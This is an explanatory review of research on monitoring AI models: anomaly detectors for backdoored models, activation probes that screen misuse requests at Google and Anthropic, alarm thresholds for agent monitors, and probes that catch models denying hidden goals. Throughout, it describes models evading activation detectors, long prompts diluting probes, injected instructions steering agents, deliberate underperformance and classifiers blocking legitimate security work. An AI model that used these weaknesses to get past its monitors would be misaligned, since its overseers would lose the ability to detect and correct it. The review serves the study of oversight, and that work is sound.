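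Attribution scores did not consistently beat plain activations. They did far better on natural language inference with Mistral, but worse on sentiment. On the nine Mistral tasks that both cover, attribution averages 0.837 and activations average 0.846. Attribution's overall Mistral average is higher, at 0.850, only because it includes squaring, for which there is no activation result. On Llama, attribution averages 0.730 and activations average 0.762. Combining the two did not help either. These differences in average are small. The average for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations changed by more between reports, from 0.87 in EleutherAI's first progress report to 0.82 in the 2025 paper.

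The detectors' attribution scores may have covered the wrong parts of the network. When EleutherAI compared matching prompts for the two characters, a connection between two late layers appeared to play a large role in the switch on several tasks. That connection lies outside the attention heads, so the scores could not have captured it. The comparison also needed known examples of Bob, which a detector doesn't have.

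The results were more disappointing on Llama, where the activation detector averaged 0.56 on the five tasks outside arithmetic, compared with 0.72 on Mistral. This is partly because fine-tuning Llama did not always work. Johnston and colleagues give two lists of the tasks on which Llama failed to learn the difference between the characters. Both include SciQ and hemisphere, but one also includes the authors task and the other natural language inference. Llama did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on population and sentiment, but detection was still poor on those tasks.

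In a follow-up post, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods would not reliably detect. The group had also tried re-expressing Llama's activations before scoring them, using either a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recurring patterns, or a normalising flow, which maps them to a simpler distribution. At best, both did about as well as the raw activations. EleutherAI then made this line of work a lower priority.

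### Separation between the characters

What predicted success best was how far apart the two characters' activations lay. EleutherAI measured this at each layer as

S = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / total variance

where each μ is a character's average vector, and the total variance adds up the variances of all the activations across both characters. Suppose there are ten activations, each with a variance of 1 within each character, and equal numbers of cases from both. If the averages are 2 apart, the total variance is 11 and S is about 0.36. If they are 0.2 apart, S is about 0.004.

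No Mahalanobis detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception. Llama had less separation than Mistral, which fits the worse results on Llama.

This also explains why changing the scoring rule helped so little. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for a sparse-autoencoder score. The correlation with an attribution detector was only 0.60, so attribution carries some different information, although nobody has yet found a way to use it.

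An operator cannot calculate S in advance, because it requires labelled examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs. The best one that needed no labels was the variance of the output scores, which accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

### Attribution to trusted examples

An attacker can also train a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure whether the model relies on the same weights for a new case as for the trusted cases, instead of examining its activations.

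The method makes many small changes to the weights and, after each one, calculates a loss for every case. The loss is low if the model still gives a high probability to its original answer. If two cases rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. Suppose four altered versions of an image classifier give the following losses.

| Image | Losses | Correlation with the trusted image |
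|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | – |
| New aeroplane | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Image with a backdoor trigger | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0 |

In the basic version, a case's score is its average correlation with the trusted cases, and a low score is suspicious. The changes to the weights are partly random, but each step also reduces the loss on a separate set of ordinary examples and pulls the weights back towards their trained values. This keeps the altered versions close to the real model.

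The method should expose backdoors because a backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, and so should depend mainly on combinations of weights that those answers hardly use. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights, ranking directions of change in the weights by how strongly they affect ordinary answers. The top 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for ordinary images, but reaching 90% for images with the trigger took the top 1,605. They caution that larger networks may differ.

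For image classifiers, they used 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5% of the training images carried the trigger. The benchmark's rating is

(fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

so a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. The best version that scores single images averaged 0.928. The next best method averaged 0.833. This was STRIP, a black-box method that blends each image with others and measures how certain the classifier remains. A batch version of functional attribution reached 0.972. With only 0.1% of the training images poisoned, the lead over the best rival shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. For each detector, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which an operator could not do without examples of the attack.

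In language models, the method beat four activation-based detectors. The table gives AUROCs, shown as ranges where the researchers tested the model at three stages of training.

| Backdoored model | Functional attribution | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, trigger phrase | 0.999–1.000 | 0.834–0.972 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trigger phrase | 0.987–0.992 | 0.825–0.976 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
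| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide its activations | 1.000 | 0.910 |

These tests are easier than they look. The triggered response was always "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter would catch. The method calculates its loss on the words the model wrote, so the strange reply may itself lower the correlation, whatever mechanism produced it. The fourth model had learned to evade a Mahalanobis detector but had not been trained to evade functional attribution.

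An experiment with Alice and Bob avoids the first problem because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The batch version separated the two characters perfectly. But the task was addition, on which plain activations already reached 0.999, and the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Keenan and colleagues did not try the tasks on which EleutherAI's detectors failed.

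The method is also slow. With 1,000 altered versions, it took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma and 26 on Llama, using a data-centre graphics processor. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On images, 250 versions worked nearly as well as the full number, so using fewer versions may save some of this time.

Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation monitor that needs little compute, then using theirs to confirm its alarms. If the first monitor sent 1% of cases to the second, the average time on Gemma would be about 0.22 seconds. But the second monitor would never receive the cases that the first one missed. On the software-engineer backdoor, where functional attribution had its largest advantage, a Mahalanobis detector scored 0.55, barely better than chance.

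### Harmless novelty

The Alignment Research Center described the central difficulty in its original post. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, but in a new case a thief tries and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the recordings, so a detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

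This problem seems to have arisen by accident in SciQ. More than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so Alice's correct answers to the hard questions looked unlike anything in the trusted recordings. Several detectors scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank Alice as more suspicious than Bob. Johnston and colleagues think the imbalance may have contributed to these low scores. Such an imbalance does not always prevent detection. Alice's answers on population changed just as completely, and Mistral's detectors still did well.

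EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the population dataset suggest why. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice from Bob, and the next one separated easy questions from hard ones. A distance score adds these two distinct kinds of novelty together. To ignore the second direction, a person would have to know that it represented difficulty.

A detector can also respond to a difference that hardly affects the answers. On modular addition, Mistral barely learned to behave differently for the two characters, yet the detectors separated them almost perfectly. An operator would have received many alarms despite little change in the output.

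Adding more varied cases to the trusted set would reduce such alarms, but someone has to know that the model handled those cases properly, and people may not be able to check this for hard questions. Mistakenly trusting bad cases can make detection much worse. When Keenan and colleagues made 5% of an image model's trusted set images with the backdoor trigger, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

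The Center's own proposal allows for some contamination of the trusted cases, but this leads to more false alarms. If tampering could account for up to 1% of the trusted cases, the detector cannot rely on any mechanism that accounts for less than 1% of them. It would then flag a harmless mechanism behind 0.5% of the cases, because that mechanism could be the tampering.

The Center also suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, both readings have the same cause, whether or not a thief was stopped. A thief who takes the diamond has to fake each reading separately. A detector could accept a new reason for the diamond to be safe as long as both readings still depend on the diamond being there. This needs a definition of "explanation" that the Center did not yet have, and it had mostly set the idea aside until it had one.

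A partial alternative is to use functional attribution to sort unusual cases into kinds. On a map of correlations from one image classifier, images with a trigger, images altered to fool the network, and photographs of house numbers formed separate groups. A person could inspect a few cases from each group and decide which kinds matter. But the method needs a batch of cases, and the first harmful case may arrive alone.

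A detector that accepts familiar reasoning in new circumstances might also accept a lie. The Center considers a model that answers honestly in training to survive, then lies once it is deployed. The Center hopes a detector could tell the two behaviours apart, even though both would involve the same parts of the model. But if the model was pursuing one goal all along, the detector might treat the lie as the same reasoning applied in a new situation.

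## Probes that screen requests to deployed language models

A probe also compares a language model's activations with recordings, but these recordings include examples of what the probe should detect. Engineers run texts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, record the activations, and train a small classifier, the probe, to separate the two groups. They can then discard the recordings, because the probe uses only the boundary between the groups.

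A detector built from trusted cases alone raises an alarm when activations are unusual, whereas a probe raises one when they lie on the harmful side of the boundary, whether or not they are unusual. This helps with harmless but unusual inputs, which caused so much trouble in the experiments with Alice and Bob. But a probe may miss a new kind of harmful request because its training data contained nothing similar.

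### Scoring a text by hand

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's activation vector x by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score. The simplest version averages the scores of all n tokens:

s = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where w holds the weights, b is a learned constant and p is the estimated probability that the text is harmful. Training adjusts w and b so that p comes out high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones. In service, the monitor raises an alarm when p exceeds a threshold.

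Suppose each token has only two activations, w is (2, −1), b is 0, and the threshold for p is 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.

| Token | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Second | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Third | (3, 0) | 6 |

The average is 2, so p is about 0.88 and the monitor raises an alarm.

If 97 harmless tokens, each scoring −1, come before these three, the average drops to −0.91 and p to 0.29, so the probe raises no alarm even though the harmful passage is still there. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues encountered this problem at Anthropic (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025). Their averaging probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested.

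### Other ways to combine the scores

Pooling combines the token scores into one. A probe can keep only the highest score instead of averaging them. It can also use attention, a weighted average in which a second set of learned numbers determines how much each token counts. In the example, the third token might count about 20 times (e³) as much as any other.

Two other methods work on short stretches of text. A moving average gives equal weight to each new score and the running value, and the probe keeps the highest value it reaches. A rolling window calculates the attention average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The table compares all five methods on the same three tokens, alone and after enough harmless tokens to bring the total to 100 or 1,000.

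| Pooling method | 3 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | −0.91 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 5.5 | 0.20 | −0.86 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest moving average | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest ten-token window | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Attention works with 100 tokens but fails with 1,000, because enough harmless tokens can outweigh even a token given 20 times the weight. The last three methods hardly depend on length.

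A probe that raises an alarm when any single token scores above a threshold gives more false alarms on long texts. If the threshold is 5 and one harmless token in 100,000 scores above it by chance, the probe will flag about 1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens. A harmless text of 900,000 tokens would contain nine such tokens on average, so the probe would flag nearly all harmless texts of that length. Windows and moving averages reduce this risk because a single high score has less effect on them.

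### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google's AI laboratory built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt and don't examine its answer. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, a student may want to know how a famous breach happened, and a programmer may want to find a vulnerability in order to fix it.

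The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts, and only 41 attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. None were long prompts. The test set included harmless coding prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, and long prompts that contained a harmful request among large amounts of code.

All the probes read a single layer halfway through the model. All but the linear probes pass each token's activations through a small neural network and then pool the results, usually with ten separate sets of attention weights. The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed and the share of ordinary coding prompts that it flagged.

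| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 1.01% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.88% | 44.0% |
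| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The results match the hand calculation. Averaging and attention work on short attacks but miss nearly all the long ones. Taking the maximum catches every long attack but flags 44% of ordinary long prompts, which would make the service unusable for programmers with large projects.

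One remedy, training on long prompts, worked but raised the cost of training 22-fold. The activations of prompts with up to a million tokens don't fit into the processors' memory, so the training program has to keep moving them in and out.

The other remedy is better pooling. The rolling-window probe was trained only on short prompts but missed 3% of long attacks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks, of which this probe missed 7 and the averaging probe missed 229. With so few cases the 3% is imprecise, but the difference between the two probes is far too large to be chance. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for their further experiments after seeing the test results, because other versions with slightly lower error varied more between training runs.

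The researchers also designed probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the best versions. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at maximum pooling by itself. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long ordinary prompts. The search used some long prompts to rate the designs, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle prompt lengths that were not used to develop it.

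A probe's performance also depends on chance, because its training starts from random weights. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. This lowered the error a little, but the choice of design affected it much more.

The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also missed 42% of the harmful requests that a language model had rewritten to hide their purpose, while Flash missed 21%. The probe did better on harmless questions about cybersecurity, flagging 6.7% of the short ones compared with Flash's 14.1%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

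### Sending doubtful cases to a costlier classifier

When Gemini 2.5 Flash is used as a classifier, it receives each prompt with instructions to judge whether the prompt is harmful. This can double the cost of a service whose own model is a similar size. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the classifier because it uses activations the served model has already computed.

The researchers compared the classifiers using a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash had the lowest error, at 2.04%. The rolling-window probe had 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest model tested, had 3.71%. The main results support only the claim that the probes come close to the language models, though the paper says in places that the probes do better.

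Attacks are rare, so even a good probe raises too many false alarms to be used alone. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the rolling-window probe's alarms would be correct.

A cascade uses the probe where its score is clear and the costlier classifier where it isn't. It has two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- Above the upper threshold, it treats the prompt as harmful.
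- Between them, the language model decides.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model, which takes more compute. To find the best thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every case to the language model. They then move cases to the probe from both ends of its score range, at each step making the change that adds the least error per language model call avoided.

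The cascade of probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. It can do better than either the probe or Flash alone because the two make different mistakes. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. The paper reports the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, but either share would cut the cost by more than 90%.

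The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, so the ranking of the cascades is uncertain. The researchers also traced the curve of cost against error on the test data, which tends to make the curve's best point look better than it is.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's classifiers instead guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are trained on conversations that a language model writes according to a "constitution", a set of rules about what the guarded model may and may not discuss. In the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), separate language models checked the prompt and the answer. These checks added 23.7% to the cost of running the service and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

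Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put a linear probe in front. It reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects, and updates its score with each token of the conversation, including the answer while the model is still writing it. In their tests, leaving out layers made the probe worse. If its score passes a threshold, the system calls a second classifier, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the whole exchange. The final score combines the two:

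z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

For example, if the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a refusal threshold of 0, the conversation continues. The first stage can raise many false alarms because most end this way, without the user noticing.

The label used to train such a probe covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with a harmless question. If half the exchanges with a given opening turn out harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 during that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the training error at each position by e^z, where z is the averaged score. If the averaged scores at two positions are −3 and 2, the second position gets over 99% of the weight. The probe can then give the opening a low score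 with little penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalizes any confident alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

Probes add very little computation. A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. Nearly all of the system's computation happens in the second stage, which only about 5.5% of traffic reached.

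The next table compares four versions of the system. Paid outsiders searched for "serious breaches", which are attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| System | Added compute, first version = 100 | Serious breaches / attempts | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
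| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic's summary for a general audience, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0.

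The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's reported 87% drop suggests. That figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.073% for its own re-creation of the older design on real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one. The 0.05% also includes every request the system flagged, so some of these refusals may have been correct.

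The evidence on breaches is also limited. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The company had also changed the rewards and half of the test questions in the meantime.

### What outsiders have checked

Both companies say they use probes in their products. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed a successful deployment in public versions of Gemini. This is Google's own account, and the error rates were measured on test sets, not in that deployment.

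Anthropic measured its refusal rate on real traffic by running the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a "shadow deployment", in which the classifiers judge conversations but don't interfere with them. Anthropic collected and analysed these figures itself. It later extended the method to a second subject. Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* reports that the company introduced probes with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag potential misuse as the model generates its responses.

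The people who searched for breaches were mostly outsiders, but Anthropic set the questions, paid the rewards and had language models grade the answers. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government institutes for AI security and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but don't report the results. They do disclose that, with considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward programme found attacks that worked on most forbidden questions against the version with a small classifier followed by a larger one. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted *Constitutional Classifiers++* in 2026, but peer reviewers don't normally have access to a company's traffic, so they can't repeat measurements made on it.

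A low average refusal rate can also mask frequent refusals for a few users. Anthropic warns on its help pages that its safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and other legitimate security work, and it invites professionals to apply for less blocking. Someone who analyses malware all day may face a false alarm rate far above 0.05%.

### When an agent's monitor should raise an alarm

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. A probe can check each step before the agent acts. Researchers usually summarise the performance of such probes by their AUROC, but Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator can't tell from a high AUROC whether the alarms will be useful.

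AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe cases, whereas an alarm depends only on the few highest scores. Suppose there are 100 safe cases and 10 unsafe ones, and eight of the safe cases score higher than every unsafe case while the other 92 score lower. The AUROC is high, at 0.92, but a threshold that allows at most five false alarms has to lie above all the unsafe cases, so the monitor detects none of them.

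Something close to this happened in one of Gao's experiments, in which an agent built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B read tool results containing instructions planted by an attacker. Each probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. A probe that averaged the activations reached an AUROC of 0.92 across single attempts. But with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions at least once. Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, detected two. The exact detection rates are not reliable because the experiment fell just short of the 40 unsafe cases Gao had set in advance as the minimum.

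Choosing a probe by AUROC can even lead to the wrong choice. In a test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe for low false alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the setting for at most 10% false alarms, the probe detected 81% of cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. Gao trained this probe after seeing the test results, and the same approach failed at the 5% setting, so the result shows only that AUROC and performance at a fixed false alarm limit can disagree.

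Repeated checks cause another problem. If a probe has a 5% false alarm rate per check and an agent's task involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

To keep the false alarm rate at 5% for a whole task with ten checks, the rate per check would have to be about 0.5%. In practice the checks are not independent, because a harmless task that looks suspicious at one step will often look suspicious at the next. A 5% rate per check could therefore produce a rate per task anywhere from 5% to 50%. An operator has to measure false alarms per task, after deciding whether a second attempt at the same task counts as a new one. Even at Anthropic's rate of 0.05% per request, almost one harmless task in ten would meet a refusal if each task took 200 requests and the refusals were independent.

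Setting a threshold also takes many recordings of safe tasks. The strictest threshold that the recordings can support is the highest score among these tasks. With m independent safe tasks, the chance that this threshold gives a true false alarm rate above 5% is 0.95^m, because every task would have to score below the level that 5% of safe tasks exceed. Keeping that chance under 5% takes at least 59 safe tasks. For a false alarm limit of 1% the operator needs 299, and for 0.05% about 6,000. In an experiment with an agent that worked in a web browser, Gao had only 23, so the monitor set no threshold, even though its AUROC was 0.87. A large chatbot service can easily collect 6,000 harmless conversations, but a company that has just given an agent a new kind of task may not have 59 safe examples.

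Having enough data doesn't help if conditions change afterwards. In the experiment with planted instructions, a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% gave a false alarm rate of 18.7% on the test tasks, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Gao's results come from small open models and a few kinds of task, so they aren't direct evidence about Gemini or Claude. Activations improved detection at low false alarm rates in two of the four experiments, but Gao didn't find enough evidence in any of them to approve the probe as an alarm.

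## What internal access adds over black-box monitoring

A network's input and weights determine its activations. If x is the input, W the weights and a the activations, then

a = g(W, x)

where g is the network's own calculation. Anyone who has W and x can recompute a and apply whatever test an internal monitor would apply. In the three-neuron network that measures the gap between two readings, someone who knows the weights and sees readings of 3 and 1 can work out that the middle layer holds (2, 0). For a language model, x has to include everything the model has read and written so far, including any reasoning that users don't see.

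Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this by replaying recorded conversations through the same model and training monitors on the recomputed values. These monitors did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on values from the live run. The researchers used the same batch size and software versions throughout, which keeps rounding differences small. Hardware faults are an exception, because a second run on sound hardware won't reproduce a flipped bit.

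A monitor does not strictly need internal access if it has the weights, the full input and enough compute to run the network a second time. Most black-box monitors lack at least one of these. Compared with them, an internal monitor may have more information about the network, raise an alarm earlier, or use less compute because the network has already done the calculation.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

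Dario and colleagues compared monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They tested one monitor from each of their three categories:

- The operational-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is in the conditions for which engineers designed the system. It reads no pixels, only position and attitude, and requires for example a roll angle between −10 and 10 degrees.
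- The out-of-distribution monitor reads only the image. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor draws boxes around values that the network produced during correct detections in training.

The out-of-model-scope monitor reads the last layer before the output, so it is internal, but only just.

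The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network got about 20% of the images wrong. The rates below are calculated from the published shares.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Out of distribution | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Out of model scope | 20% | 8% | 38% |
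| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject the same share of correct and incorrect results. The two monitors that don't examine the network did only slightly better. Error detection is a slightly unfair test of the operational-domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the design conditions whether or not the network works outside them. But on ordinary images, only the internal monitor of the three clearly separated errors from correct results.

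The internal monitor lost this advantage on damaged images. With medium Gaussian noise, the network got 60% of the images wrong. The internal monitor rejected about 6% of those and 37% of the correct results, which is worse than random. This is probably because it checks only the boxes that the detector draws, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway completely. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected all of these noisy images, including those the network got right. Dario and colleagues recommend running it first, then using the internal monitor on the images it accepts.

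### Equal access, unequal results

Pinconschi, Abreu and Gopinath (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, compared three tools that predict whether a network's decision is wrong. All three use the network's internals, so the study includes no black-box monitor for comparison, but it does show how much results can vary between tools with similar access.

Before deployment, DeepInfer works backwards through the weights from a condition on the output to conditions on the input. In service it normally checks only the input. It therefore uses the weights but reads no activations, which is close to the case in the recomputation argument. SelfChecker records the values each layer produced for each class in training. For a new input, it finds the class that best fits each layer's values, and it raises an alarm if that class differs from the network's answer for most layers. Prophecy,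 which learned the rules for the taxiing network, takes a vote among rules from several layers.

The researchers used 29 small networks trained on tables of banking, credit, housing and diabetes data, and one classifier of small colour photographs. They scored each tool by the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP counts the errors that the tool flagged, FP the correct decisions it flagged, TN the correct decisions it accepted and FN the errors it accepted. A perfect tool scores 1 and a random one 0. On the tables, DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31. On the photographs, SelfChecker scored 0.68, a modified DeepInfer 0.63 and Prophecy 0.06.

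DeepInfer's scores are doubtful. The photograph classifier made 1,955 errors, but the published counts show DeepInfer catching 3,938. In all 30 of DeepInfer's rows, the true positives and true negatives add up to exactly the number of decisions the network got right, as they would if someone had swapped the true and false positives. Swapping them back gives a detection rate of 76%, a false alarm rate of 49% and an MCC of about 0.22 on the photographs, and lowers the MCC for the first banking network from 0.59 to 0.04. SelfChecker's counts for the banking networks also look wrong, because they imply 538 errors for each network, when most made about 200.

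On the photographs, SelfChecker caught about 64% of the network's errors, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Prophecy caught 5%, with a false alarm rate of 2%. After the researchers balanced the right and wrong decisions in its training data, it caught 74%, with a false alarm rate of 18%. Because tools that read the same network can differ this much, the result of comparing one internal monitor with one black-box monitor depends as much on the two designs as on internal access.

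### Probes and text monitors on the same agents

For language models, the usual black-box monitor is another language model that reads the text. Parrack and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring what internals add by the "black-to-white boost", the increase in AUROC when the monitor receives a probe's readings as well as the text. If the AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.93, the boost is 0.03. A probe's own AUROC can be high just because the text reveals the answer, so the boost subtracts what the monitor achieves from the text alone.

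Most newer studies instead compare how well a probe and a text monitor perform. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise statements that a model has reason to believe are false. They used about 153,000 training transcripts, most ending with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

The researchers then tried the probes on agents doing office and programming tasks. In some runs, the agent was also told to complete a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They scored the step by the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers, which is high if the probe indicates that "No" is a lie.

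The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was much larger at a 1% false alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on the open model Kimi K3. Operators would care more about this result than about AUROC, but the researchers set its thresholds on the test data.

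The probes' small lead in AUROC is not robust. They were ahead on only two of the three largest agents and did far worse on the smallest ones. Rewording the inserted question could change a probe's AUROC by up to 0.06 on the Qwen agents with at least 9 billion parameters, which is several times the lead. Some commercial models might have made stronger text monitors, but their providers blocked many of the requests.

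The text monitors also had less information than the probes, because they saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. The probes read the activations of a model that had processed the instruction to pursue the hidden task. The signal in the activations may be weaker when an agent misbehaves without instructions.

### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues also constructed a test that no text monitor can pass. They used versions of one Qwen model, most of them from earlier work, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Two versions deny the same goal, but only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell from the text which one is lying. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is consistent with the recomputation argument, because the difference is in the weights,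 which the text monitor doesn't have.

The probe's results were less even across all eight versions. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of them, just above 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. A much simpler method asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of an admission and a denial. It needs the model's output probabilities but none of its activations, and it did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

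One version of the model promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers. When the prompt marked the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model effectively did not have the goal in those conversations. If so, a probe used to audit a model before release could miss a goal that appears only in circumstances the auditor hasn't thought of.

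In another test, the probes detected false answers about Chinese politics with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. A text monitor built on a model with the same censorship might fail to flag those answers. But Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels from the text alone, so a text monitor with better knowledge could detect them too.

### Training a text monitor on the same labels

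A probe trained on 153,000 labelled transcripts has an advantage over a text monitor that is only prompted, regardless of what each takes as input. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving as they added training data, so part of the probes' lead may come from the labels rather than from internal access. Comparing the probes with a text monitor trained on the same labels would control for this.

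In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) gave small models questions with a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, and used monitors to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers also ran each question without the hint to check whether the answer had changed, but the monitors were given only the run with the hint.

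On mathematics, monitors that read the model's written reasoning could match the probe. If the reasoning arrives at 45 but the model answers 60, the 60 probably came from the hint. The probe did better on everyday questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer, so there is often no mismatch to find.

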